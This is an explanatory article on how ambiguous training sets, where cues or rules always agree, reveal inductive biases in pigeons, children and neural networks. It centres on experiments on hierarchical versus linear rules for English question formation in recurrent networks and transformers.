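# Training on Cues That Always Agree: Ambiguous Training Sets as Tests of Inductive Bias

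## How the experiment works: training cues that agree, test cues that conflict

An ambiguous training set is a collection of labelled examples on which two or more rules always give the same answer. Psychologists, linguists and machine-learning researchers deliberately build such sets to train a learner, such as a pigeon, a child or a neural network. They then test the learner on new cases where the rules give different answers. Because the training examples didn't favour any of the rules, the researchers take the learner's choice as evidence of a leaning that came from somewhere else.

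Suppose a learner is trained to label red triangles A and blue squares B, and gets both right. It must then label a blue triangle and a red square. If it labels the blue triangle B and the red square A, it is using colour. If it gives the opposite answers, it is using shape.

| | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Training: label A | Test: A by colour, B by shape |
| Blue | Test: B by colour, A by shape | Training: label B |

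A cue is a property of the input that predicts the correct label, in this example colour or shape. Many papers call it a feature. A rule is a way of mapping inputs to outputs, such as "red things are A, whatever their shape". The conflict set is the set of held-out cases on which the candidate rules disagree, here the blue triangles and red squares. A cue's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in the training data, which is 100% for both colour and shape.

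Inductive bias is anything other than the current training data that makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit the data equally well. McCoy, Frank and Linzen, in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), illustrate it with a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". A learner that prefers shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one that prefers colour will conclude that it means "blue object". Learners can disagree in this way about any finite set of examples.

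The practical worry is that a network may learn a cue its designers did not intend. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a car classifier trained on photographs that mostly show cars on highways. Ordinary training does not stop the network from recognising the highway instead of the car. Its accuracy can stay high on similar photographs, and the fault appears only when a photograph shows a car somewhere else.

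A learner might choose colour over shape only because it cannot tell shapes apart. Researchers therefore add an unambiguous control task to check whether the learner can learn one cue by itself. For shape, they might train a fresh copy of the learner on red triangles labelled A and red squares labelled B.

### Why the choice reflects a prior

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the reasoning precise. The odds between the two rules after training are

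P(colour rule | data) / P(shape rule | data) = [P(data | colour rule) / P(data | shape rule)] × [P(colour rule) / P(shape rule)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two rules fit the training labels. Both fit them perfectly, so the ratio is 1, and the odds after training (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds). A learner that starts at four to one in favour of shape stays at four to one, however many examples of this kind it sees.

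This depends on the two likelihoods being equal, and a small departure matters a great deal. Imagine a learner that assumes one label in a hundred is wrong, and let a single red square with the label A slip into its training set. The colour rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the shape rule gives it 0.01. The one example multiplies the odds by 99, and four to one for shape becomes about 25 to one for colour. (Adding a small share of such examples deliberately goes by the name of inoculation.)

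The argument also assumes that only two rules fit the training data. Even in the coloured-shapes example, four rules fit, because training fixes the labels of two cells in the table and leaves the other two free.

| Rule | Red triangle (training) | Blue square (training) | Blue triangle (test) | Red square (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | B | A |
| A if a triangle | A | B | A | B |
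| A only if red and a triangle | A | B | B | B |
| A if red or a triangle | A | B | A | A |

A learner that answers A only for red triangles will answer B on both kinds of conflict case. That answer agrees with colour on the blue triangles and with shape on the red squares. Averaging the scores over equal numbers of each makes the learner appear evenly split between colour and shape, although it is consistently following a third rule. Scoring the two cases separately would show this.

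A neural network learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to its weights that reduce its errors, and it need not hold anything like a list of rules with a probability for each. Its "prior" is an analogy for the combined effect of its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Even a learner that did follow Bayes' rule, given odds of four to one between two rules, might always apply the more likely one or might apply it 80% of the time. Answers on a conflict set are therefore better evidence of which rule the prior favours than of how strongly the prior favours it.

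### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of conflict cases on which the learner's answer matches a given rule. If 70 of 100 answers match the colour rule and 30 match the shape rule, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. They sum to one because A and B are the only possible answers and the rules never agree on a conflict case. If the learner can also choose a third label or answer in free text, some answers will fit neither rule, so a low share for colour no longer implies a high share for shape.

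McCoy and colleagues had this problem with networks trained to turn statements into questions. Most of the networks rarely produced the exact sentence either candidate rule called for, because they cut sentences short and confused similar words. The researchers therefore scored only the first word of each question. For most networks, that word was one of the two relevant auxiliary verbs more than 98% of the time, so the two shares summed to almost one.

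Measuring an architecture's bias also requires many training runs, because runs that differ only in random seed can produce networks that follow different rules. The seed is the number that fixes a run's initial weights and data order. In one architecture that McCoy and colleagues tested, the share of answers following one rule ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds.

### Reynolds's pigeons and the single-cue test

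The design is much older than its use on neural networks. In "Attention in the Pigeon" (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a lit key. Pecks at a white triangle on a red background sometimes earned food, and pecks at a white circle on a green background never did. After six training sessions, according to Vila and Monroy's *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (2015), Reynolds showed the birds each component alone: the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and the green with no figure. No peck earned food in this phase, so the test could not teach the birds which components to peck.

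Johnson, Kinder and Scarboro write in *Determination of selective stimulus control by part of a compound SΔ* (1969) that one bird pecked only at the red background and the other only at the triangle. Vila and Monroy make the weaker claim that each bird pecked more at its favoured component. In both accounts, the two birds relied on different cues after the same training.

Reynolds ran a single-cue test, in which one cue appears without the other. A conflict test would have needed a triangle on green or a circle on red, and he showed neither. If a bird pecks at the triangle alone and also at red alone, it has learned both cues, but this doesn't show which one it would follow if they disagreed. A conflict test shows which cue a learner follows, but not whether it has learned anything about the other.

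If a learner doesn't respond to a cue tested alone, that is only weak evidence that it failed to learn the cue. In an experiment reviewed by Vila and Monroy, Wilkie and Mason (1976) gave pigeons similar training and then measured how quickly they learned a new discrimination with each component separately. By that measure, both components had gained some control over the birds' pecking. In two other replications in the review, pigeons tended to favour colour, so the even split between Reynolds's two birds may have been due to chance in a very small sample.

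Reynolds also lacked a baseline. His birds hardly pecked at the circle or the green background, which could mean they had learned to avoid both or had never been inclined to peck at one of them. To establish a baseline, Johnson and colleagues first trained eight pigeons to peck about equally at four stimuli: a vertical line, a horizontal line, a red background and a green one. Four of the birds then learned to tell one rewarded stimulus from one unrewarded stimulus before they saw the lines and colours combined, with both cues predicting food.

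In the final test, these four birds gave 45% to 48% of their pecks to the rewarded stimulus they had learned first and almost none to its unrewarded partner. The components added later received between 21% and 33% each, close to the 25% they would have received at the outset. The earlier training had almost entirely determined which cue the birds used. A learner's history can produce an inductive bias as easily as its innate make-up can.

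In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) gave both kinds of test to the same six pigeons. Each training picture had five coloured circles. One circle always matched the category, while each of the other four matched it in three pictures out of four. Despite this difference in reliability, the training set was still ambiguous, because a pigeon could categorise every picture correctly by following either the fully reliable circle or the majority of the other four.

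When only the reliable circle was visible, the birds chose its category on 79.9% of trials. When only the other four were visible, they were right on 58.3%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. When the two sources conflicted, they followed the reliable circle on 76.4% of trials. Individual birds differed widely. According to a model fitted to each bird's choices, one pigeon attended only to the reliable circle, while four others spread their attention over several circles. The result is also not a pure measure of bias, because the reliable circle predicted the category better than any other single circle in the training data.

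### People, children and invented language games

In the 1960s the psychologists Thomas Trabasso and Gordon Bower studied the same situation in people, calling the cues "redundant relevant cues." Their subjects learned by trial and error to sort patterns into categories, and in some problems either of two attributes was enough to sort correctly. *Component learning* (1964) models a related four-category task as two single-cue problems that a person solves independently, each in one all-or-nothing step. If people learn this way, a person given two redundant cues could learn either one or both.

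Trabasso's thesis work found that people learned faster when colour was available as an additional cue. Groups that could not have solved the first problem by colour showed perfect transfer to a harder problem. Among groups that could have, transfer was somewhat positive in one and slightly negative in another, as one would expect if some of those people had relied on colour and learned little else.

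People also bring prior knowledge to the task, and a single word can affect whether they use it. *Redundant Relevant Cues*, a teaching slide from the University of California, Irvine, describes an experiment in which the positive examples are balloons that are both yellow and stretched. One group learns which balloons are "alphas" and the other learns which ones inflate. The hypothesis was that the second group would attend to the stretching, while attention in the first group would vary. Both groups see the same balloons, so such a difference would have to come from prior knowledge.

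Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) reduced the training set to one object. As Scientific American recounts, they showed children an unfamiliar wooden object, called it a "dax", and then showed them seven others that matched it in some respects but not others. The researcher sometimes held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes held up two and asked which was the dax. A child shown two objects has to choose between cues, but a child shown one at a time can accept both a shape match and a texture match, so the acceptance rates for the two cues need not sum to one. Two- and three-year-olds and adults all extended the name to objects of the same shape despite changes in size or texture, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

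The linguist Colin Wilson used this design in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias* (2006) and called it the "poverty of the stimulus method", after Chomsky's argument that the speech children hear does not determine the grammar they acquire. Later work on language models uses the term "poverty of the stimulus design".

Wilson taught 22 students an invented language game. One group heard "k" turn into "ch" before the vowel of "cape", and the other heard the same change before the vowel of "keep". Both groups also heard "k" remain unchanged before the vowel of "cop". Neither heard what happened to "k" before the other group's vowel.

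The conflict in this experiment is between two rules rather than two cues. For the "cape" group, "change k before this vowel" and "change k before any vowel made at the front of the mouth" agree on every training word but disagree on words like "keep". Students who had learned the change before the "cape" vowel extended it to the "keep" vowel, but those who had learned it before the "keep" vowel did not extend it to the "cape" vowel. If students tended to extend any new pattern, both groups would have done so.

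Wilson's explanation is that people favour changes between sounds that are hard to tell apart. He cites an earlier listening experiment in which people who heard "k" through noise mistook it for "ch" 35% of the time before the "keep" vowel and 13% before the "cop" vowel. Wilson built this preference into a statistical model of grammar as a prior, which let the model's weights move more freely for changes between similar sounds. A version without the preference predicted that students would extend the game to new words but not to new vowels, and it fitted their answers less well. His subjects were adults who had used English all their lives, and Wilson acknowledges that they brought other knowledge to the task.

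## Question formation in networks trained on ambiguous sentences

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "do" or "can", to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules give this result. The main-auxiliary rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the sentence's main verb. The first-auxiliary rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

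The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" because its subject contains a relative clause, "that don't dance", with its own auxiliary. The main-auxiliary rule moves "do", the auxiliary of the main verb "chuckle", and produces "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The first-auxiliary rule moves "don't", the leftmost auxiliary, and produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which is not English.

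Linguists call the main-auxiliary rule hierarchical because it depends on how words group into nested phrases, and the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order. Noam Chomsky used this contrast to argue that children have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules.

A relative clause on the object causes no conflict between moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one. In "The newts do see my yak who does fly", the first auxiliary, "do", is also the main auxiliary. Researchers can therefore make a training set ambiguous by leaving out questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject.

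### The sentences and the scoring

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 networks on this task. McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 for a larger study in 2020, using sentences generated by a small artificial grammar with a 68-word vocabulary. The training set had 100,000 examples, and the last symbol of each input indicated whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question.

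| Statement | Copy it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | Training | Training |
| Relative clause on the object | Training | Training |
| Relative clause on the subject | Training | Conflict set only |

The copying examples expose the networks to relative clauses on subjects without showing how to form questions from such sentences. Without these examples, a network might learn that subjects never have relative clauses, and the conflict set would mainly test how it handles an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

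The conflict set, which the researchers call the generalization set, had 10,000 examples. They scored only the first word of each question, so they left out sentences whose two auxiliaries were identical. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could pick the right auxiliary just by matching it to the subject.

### Recurrent units and attention

Each network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the statement one word at a time and, after each word, updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that stores what it has read. The decoder starts from the encoder's final hidden state and writes the output one word at a time.

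The 2020 study compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates the hidden state after each word. The simple recurrent network (SRN) is the most basic. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory unit (LSTM) add gates that control how much old information to keep.

McCoy and colleagues also varied attention, a mechanism that gives the decoder access to the encoder's state after every word rather than only the last. In location-based attention, the decoder's state alone determines which positions it draws on, while in content-based attention, what the encoder stored at each position also matters. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights for each of the nine combinations. The table gives the median share of conflict cases in which the first word was the main auxiliary.

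| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The SRN without attention confused words of the same part of speech so often that it never learned the training task, so its answers on sentences where the cues conflict are uninformative. Of the other eight combinations of network and attention, only two usually moved the main auxiliary. Content-based attention gave the SRN a higher score than location-based attention did but gave the GRU a much lower one, so neither kind makes networks in general more likely to move the main auxiliary.

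In the 2018 experiment, the GRU with attention was the only one of six architectures with a strong preference for the main auxiliary. Its attention was location-based, and the researchers might have reported the opposite result for the same recurrent unit if they had used content-based attention.

Results also varied widely between seeds, which the medians don't show. The SRN with content-based attention had a median of 0.64, which counts as a preference for the main auxiliary, but its scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds. In 2018, one LSTM with attention was almost perfect on the conflict set, although most networks of that type scored low.

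A network with a low score may still have identified the main auxiliary. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the main auxiliary from the encoder's final state. These classifiers did well on all the GRU and LSTM architectures, including the ones that nearly always moved the first auxiliary, so the information was available even when the decoder put a different word at the front.

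High first-word scores can also mislead, because a question can begin with the right word and still break the main-auxiliary rule. For the 2018 GRUs with attention, 24% of outputs on the conflict set moved the main auxiliary to the front but deleted the other auxiliary. From "His newt who can giggle could swim", such a network might produce "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", which neither rule generates. Another 21% moved the main auxiliary and deleted nothing, a common error among children learning English. Only 3% moved the main auxiliary and deleted it from its original position, as the rule requires. The first-word score therefore measures which auxiliary a network selects, but is weak evidence of whether the network can carry out the whole rule.

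The 2018 experiment also used two versions of the language. In one, the auxiliaries were "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change with the subject. In the other, they were "do", "does" and their negatives, which must agree with the subject. In "The walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", for example, the second auxiliary agrees with "walruses" even though "newt" is closer. All six architectures moved the main auxiliary significantly more often in the language with agreement. The question examples were ambiguous in both languages, so evidence about hierarchy elsewhere in the training data affected the result.

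### Why GRUs and LSTMs differed

Engineers often treat GRUs and LSTMs as interchangeable, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.05 with location-based attention was a surprise. McCoy and colleagues suspected a difference in how the two units store numbers. An LSTM updates its memory, called the cell state, as follows:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here c(t) is the cell state after word t, and g(t) is the new information. The gates f(t) and i(t), each between 0 and 1, set how much old information to keep and how much new to add. Both gates can be close to 1 at once, so a value in the cell state can grow with every word. This lets an LSTM count words and so record their linear positions. In a GRU, the weights on old and new information always sum to one, which "squashes" the hidden state into the range from −1 to 1.

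The researchers built an LSTM with the same restriction:

c(t) = [f(t) / (f(t) + i(t))] × c(t−1) + [i(t) / (f(t) + i(t))] × g(t)

Adding squashing to the LSTM raised its median share of main auxiliaries from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing squashing from the GRU lowered its share from 0.78 to 0.54. The idea about counting fits both changes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM with squashing still scored lower than the GRU without it.

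### Networks designed around sentence structure

The ordered-neurons LSTM was designed to build in hierarchy directly. The values in its cell state have a fixed order, and the network can change one only if it changes every earlier value at least as much. This makes the memory behave somewhat like a stack of nested phrases. The network got 93% of the ordinary test sentences exactly right, but it chose the main auxiliary in only 5% of conflict cases. Earlier work by Dyer and colleagues found that this design recovers sentence structure hardly any better than an ordinary LSTM, which probably explains the failure on conflict cases.

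McCoy and colleagues then gave networks the correct parse tree of each sentence, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. A tree-based encoder combines the words pair by pair, following the tree, until one vector remains. A tree-based decoder splits that vector back into words. Networks with just a tree-based encoder still preferred the first auxiliary, and those with just a tree-based decoder failed the ordinary test. Only networks with both passed that test and preferred the main auxiliary. They also got 69% of the conflict questions entirely right, while every other model got close to 0%.

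As a control task, the researchers trained tree-based and sequential GRUs on unambiguous examples of each rule. This tested whether a tree-based network could learn a linear rule, since its success would be trivial if it could not. Both kinds of network reached 100% first-word accuracy on both rules. The tree-based network could therefore have learned the first-auxiliary rule, so its behaviour after ambiguous training reflected a bias.

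The bias depended on correct trees inside the network, and disappeared when the researchers replaced them with trees that always branched to the right. Adding brackets to the text to mark the correct phrases improved a sequential GRU, but its first-word accuracy stayed below 50%. The successful network therefore began with much of the structure that a learner would otherwise have to discover.

### Tense reinflection as a second test

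A network might move the main auxiliary because of some quirk of the task, such as how often certain word sequences occur. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a real hierarchical bias should also appear on other tasks, and that a quirk of one task probably would not. Their second task, tense reinflection, was to rewrite a past-tense sentence in the present tense.

An ordinary English verb has the same past-tense form for singular and plural subjects, but different present-tense forms. To rewrite "My zebra by the yaks swam" in the present tense, a network has to choose between "swims" and "swim". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", and gives "swims". The linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". In the training set, the two rules always gave the same verb.

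The ordered-neurons LSTM and all nine combinations of recurrent unit and attention overwhelmingly followed the most recent noun. The nine included the GRU and the SRN that had preferred the main auxiliary in question formation. Only the fully tree-based network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, so the researchers attributed a general hierarchical bias to it alone. They left open why the GRU and the SRN had preferred the main auxiliary.

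They also trained a GRU on both tasks at once, with one task ambiguous and the other unambiguously hierarchical. This usually made little difference. The exception was an ambiguous tense task whose sentences contained auxiliaries, as the question sentences did. The network followed the hierarchical rule on this task, but the researchers suspected that it had learned to do so from the question data, which included sentences such as "My zebras by the yak do read" that directly show a verb agreeing with a distant subject.

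Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, studied the same question in transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Transformers relate words to one another using attention instead of recurrence. Over ten seeds, the median transformer put the main auxiliary first in 0.03% of conflict cases, with almost no variation. The transformers also followed the linear rule for tense.

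Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, the networks had to make a sentence negative, as in "Because the cat will swim the bird will not sing". Networks of every type tended to put "not" before the first verb instead of the main one. In the other, they had to identify whom "himself" refers to in "The boy by the king sees himself", and the transformers mostly chose the king. LSTMs without attention did better, with a median of 65.8% hierarchical answers. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammar benchmarks because of huge training sets, not a helpful architectural bias.

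### Pretraining on ordinary text

Later experiments kept the question task and changed the training conditions. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) call the results of this research mixed and attribute the differences largely to the form of the task, the training objective and the learner's built-in biases. They also warn that the experimental designs vary too much to compare directly.

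In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) varied what the networks had learned beforehand. They took T5 and BART, two transformers already trained on large amounts of English text, and the multilingual versions mT5 and mBART. They trained each further on ambiguous question examples. For comparison, they trained small LSTMs and transformers from scratch.

The researchers added German and a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones. For "The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", the hierarchical rule moves the object, "your orangutans", to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun, "yak". The table shows how often each network moved the word that the hierarchical rule requires in cases where the two rules conflict.

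| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.87 | – | 1.00 |
| BART, pretrained | 0.96 | – | 1.00 |
| mT5, pretrained | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mBART, pretrained | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The pretrained networks were also much larger than the ones trained from scratch, so size could have explained the gap. Mueller and colleagues checked this by training the same architectures from random weights. These networks relied mainly on linear rules, which suggests that pretraining caused the gap.

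However, ordinary English includes some questions whose subjects contain relative clauses, so the pretraining data may already have included the kind of example that the researchers withheld. The result shows that a transformer can bring a hierarchical bias from earlier training to a new task, but not that the architecture supplies this bias.

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) asked which features of pretraining matter. They compared versions of T5 that differed in depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of each layer). In a linear fit, adding parameters as extra layers improved accuracy nearly three times as much as adding them to the feed-forward layers, and more than five times as much as using them to widen the embeddings (the vectors that represent words).

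The kind of pretraining text also mattered. After pretraining on 5 million words of speech to children, a small T5 moved the main auxiliary in 73% of conflict cases, compared with 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, the rate rose clearly above 50% only after a billion words.

### Longer training and a different objective

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) returned to training transformers from scratch, but for much longer than earlier researchers, who had stopped once accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off. At that point, Murty and colleagues' transformers averaged below 50% on the conflict sets for both questions and tense. After 300,000 training steps, the mean had reached about 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect.

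Murty and colleagues called this late change "structural grokking". Grokking is a sudden or gradual improvement on new cases long after a network has mastered its training data. They tested networks with 2 to 10 layers, and those of intermediate depth usually succeeded, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues therefore attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too soon and, in part, to using networks of the wrong depth.

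The experiments also differed in their training objective. Petty and Frank trained their transformers to produce an output sentence from an input sentence, and only errors in the output counted. Murty and colleagues used a language-modelling objective, which trains a network to predict every word from the words before it, so errors in predicting the input statement counted too.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) separated the two explanations by comparing five training objectives, each used for 300,000 steps on question formation. Transformers trained by language modelling moved the main auxiliary in about 76% of conflict cases, averaged over five seeds. No other objective matched this, even when the researchers varied the networks' depth, width and number of attention heads, so long training was evidently not enough without a suitable objective.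 Even with language modelling, the hierarchical answers came well after the networks had mastered the ordinary test.

The next best objective was a version of language modelling that counted errors only in the output. With 12 layers, it averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. Predicting the input may therefore help without always being necessary.

Ahuja and colleagues also retested the GRU and found that a two-layer GRU learned the main-auxiliary rule when they trained it by language modelling, but not when they trained it to map statements to questions. McCoy and colleagues had only trained networks to map statements to questions, so their conclusion about recurrent networks also depended on that objective.

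Ahuja and colleagues explain this in terms of what the network has to predict. The first-auxiliary rule looks simpler if the network only has to pick one word. But a language model has to predict whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar may describe all of them more simply than a linear one. The researchers used Bayes' rule to compare the two kinds of grammar on a simplified agreement task. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior probability. In one case the linear grammar had the higher probability, and the transformers failed to generalize hierarchically.

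### Two rules inside one network

A network that mostly follows one rule can still contain a subnetwork that follows the other. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both kinds of subnetwork by pruning, which here meant switching off some of a transformer's attention heads while leaving its weights unchanged. They started with a partly trained network that moved the main auxiliary in 30% of conflict cases. One selection of heads raised this to 100%. Another lowered it to 0% while keeping ordinary test accuracy at 100%, as a network following the first-auxiliary rule would.

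The heads for the first-auxiliary rule became detectable after about 6,000 training steps, and those for the main-auxiliary rule after about 9,000. Both sets remained detectable for most of training, even as the full network moved towards the main-auxiliary rule. The researchers used 100 conflict examples to choose which heads to keep, but this pruning is unlikely to have created the rules, because the same procedure failed on networks with random weights.

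They then added 10,000 examples that fitted only the main-auxiliary rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. With these examples added, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the first-auxiliary rule, despite trying 128 pruning settings. The network seems to have kept both rules because its original training set was ambiguous.

### The effect of the copied sentences

The copying examples did more than familiarize networks with relative clauses. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the question examples fixed and changed only the sentences to be copied. They trained transformers with a language-modelling objective for 300,000 steps, using 50 seeds for each training set.

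Some copied sentences were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Others were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end. The networks strongly favoured the main-auxiliary rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, but none of the 50 networks learned it when no copied sentences were centre-embedded.

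The networks may have failed those cases only because the sentences were unfamiliar, since every conflict case has a relative clause on its subject. A finer comparison supports this explanation. When training included no centre-embedded sentences, the networks put the main auxiliary first about 25% of the time, which is chance among the four auxiliaries, so they had learned neither rule. When 1% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, that rate dropped to 0%, and the networks consistently moved the first auxiliary.

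Replacing just 1% of a centre-embedded training set with right-branching sentences made networks much less likely to learn the main-auxiliary rule. Mixed sets also made many runs unstable. Accuracy on the conflict set swung up and down during training, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by averaging the absolute change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart.

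The stable runs ended close to either 100% or 0%. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, some stable runs ended near 100% and others near 0%, so an average of 50% across them would not describe any single run.

The variety of sentence structures had an effect separate from that of the mix of examples. The researchers kept 50,000 centre-embedded copying examples but varied the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the networks handled familiar structures correctly but did not extend the rule to unfamiliar ones. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the main-auxiliary rule.

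Results for tense reinflection depended on the data in a similar way. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching conflict cases. As the share rose towards 50%, most networks learned to make the verb agree with its subject in both right-branching and centre-embedded sentences.

Architecture can still affect the result. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes transformers with a built-in stack, a memory suited to tracking nested phrases. These models had a much stronger hierarchical bias than standard architectures, especially on question formation, without needing the correct parse trees that McCoy and colleagues had supplied. But the advantage varied by task, and the researchers expect it to depend on the training data, as Qin and colleagues found for ordinary transformers.

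## Child-scale language input and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Researchers chose the sentences in the question-formation experiments so that two rules would fit. Chomsky claimed that children face much the same situation naturally. The speech they hear hardly ever shows which rule is right, yet they learn the right one, and he concluded that they are born with something that guides them to it. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. For yes-no questions, it has four steps:

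- The speech children hear does not contain enough evidence to single out the main-auxiliary rule.
- Children learn that rule anyway.
- They must therefore bring a bias that favours it over rules such as moving the first auxiliary.
- That bias is innate and specific to language.

The claims about what children hear and what they learn are empirical. If both are true, children must have some bias, as must any learner that consistently picks one rule from an ambiguous training set. But the bias need not be innate. Earlier training gave pigeons and transformers their biases, and a three-year-old has already heard millions of words, so a preference for hierarchical rules could come from other parts of the language. Even an innate preference might not be specific to language, since it could be a general preference for compact descriptions.

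In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues name four influences on what a child comes to know: innate factors specific to language, more general innate factors, experience, and natural law. They see poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments as a way to isolate the language-specific innate factors, which they hope to reduce to a minimum.

Their model case is an experiment on honeybees by Dyer and Dickinson (1994), who let novice bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. The bees' first morning flight was under a heavily overcast sky. Back at the hive, their dances correctly directed other bees to fly away from the unseen sun, although the sun had been in the direction of the food on every earlier trip. The researchers knew exactly what these bees had experienced, but nobody can restrict a child's exposure to English in this way, so the argument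 about children depends on estimates of what they hear.

### What children hear and what they say

Direct evidence for a rule consists of examples of the construction it governs. "Can the boy who has talked read?" is direct evidence for the main-auxiliary rule because the first-auxiliary rule would not produce it. Indirect evidence comes from related constructions, such as other sentences in which a word depends on the phrase structure. Linguists also distinguish positive evidence, which shows that a sentence is acceptable, from negative evidence, such as a parent's correction, which shows that a sentence is unacceptable.

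Legate and Yang (2002) estimated that direct positive evidence makes up less than 0.1% of sentences spoken to children. Pullum and Scholz (2002) found examples of it in the Wall Street Journal, in literature and, arguably, in speech to children. Both findings can be right because the construction could occur in children's input but be rare.

Whether rare examples are enough depends on how much error the learner expects. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) points out that counting examples can overstate or understate the evidence a learner has. The learner may dismiss the counted examples as noise, or may use evidence that nobody thought to count.

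To test whether children learn the main-auxiliary rule, Crain and Nakayama (1987) had them turn statements with a relative clause on the subject into questions. Children aged from 3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months got 38% right, and those up to 5 years 11 months got 80% right. Most of the younger children's errors fit a hierarchical rule. A typical error puts the main auxiliary at the front but leaves it in its original place too, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?"

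Children very rarely make errors that fit the first-auxiliary rule, though Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) recorded some. There is therefore stronger evidence that children avoid this rule than that they master the correct one early.

### Word pairs and grammars as indirect evidence

Reali and Christiansen argued in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005) that ordinary speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell correct questions from incorrect ones. One of their learners, a bigram model, scores a sentence by how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs. They gave it 100 pairs of questions such as "Are men who are tall happy?" and "Are men who tall are happy?" It scored the correct question higher 96% of the time.

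Kam and colleagues (2008) traced this success to a coincidence in English. The pair "who is" is common in speech to children because many questions begin with it, such as "Who is that?" Its frequency raises the score of "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?", even though "who" has a different function there. When Kam and colleagues gave "who" and "that" separate labels wherever they introduced a relative clause, the model lost most of its advantage. Berwick and colleagues repeated the test and extended it to a trigram model, which uses groups of three words.

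| Model | Test sentences | Correct with ordinary words | Correct with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Reali and Christiansen's | 96% | 69% |
| Bigram | Kam and colleagues' | 87% | 20% |
| Trigram | Reali and Christiansen's | 95% | 74% |

The model chose the correct question for 20% of the pairs and the wrong one for 38%, and was undecided on the other 42%. Kam and colleagues acknowledged that children might benefit from hearing the same word in both uses. If so, the separate labels removed a cue that children could use.

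Reali and Christiansen also trained small recurrent networks on sequences of word categories. After a sequence like "Is the boy who", these networks predicted a verb much more strongly than an adjective. In Berwick and colleagues' version of the corpus, a pronoun came before a verb 2,504 times and before an adjective 250 times, so the networks may have learned little more than which categories tend to occur next to each other. A learner that favours common word pairs can pass this test without learning either question rule.

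Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) looked for indirect evidence in the corpus as a whole. They used Bayes' rule to compare complete grammars:

P(grammar | corpus) ∝ P(corpus | grammar) × P(grammar)

Perfors and colleagues scored each candidate grammar on a prior, P(grammar), which was higher for grammars with fewer symbols, and on how well the grammar predicted speech to children. The candidates were a memorized list of sentence patterns, regular grammars (which can only extend a sentence at one end), and context-free grammars (which can nest one phrase inside another). A context-free grammar scored highest. It could also analyse questions with a relative clause on the subject, although the corpus contained no such questions. Perfors and colleagues concluded that a learner could infer phrase structure without innate knowledge specific to language.

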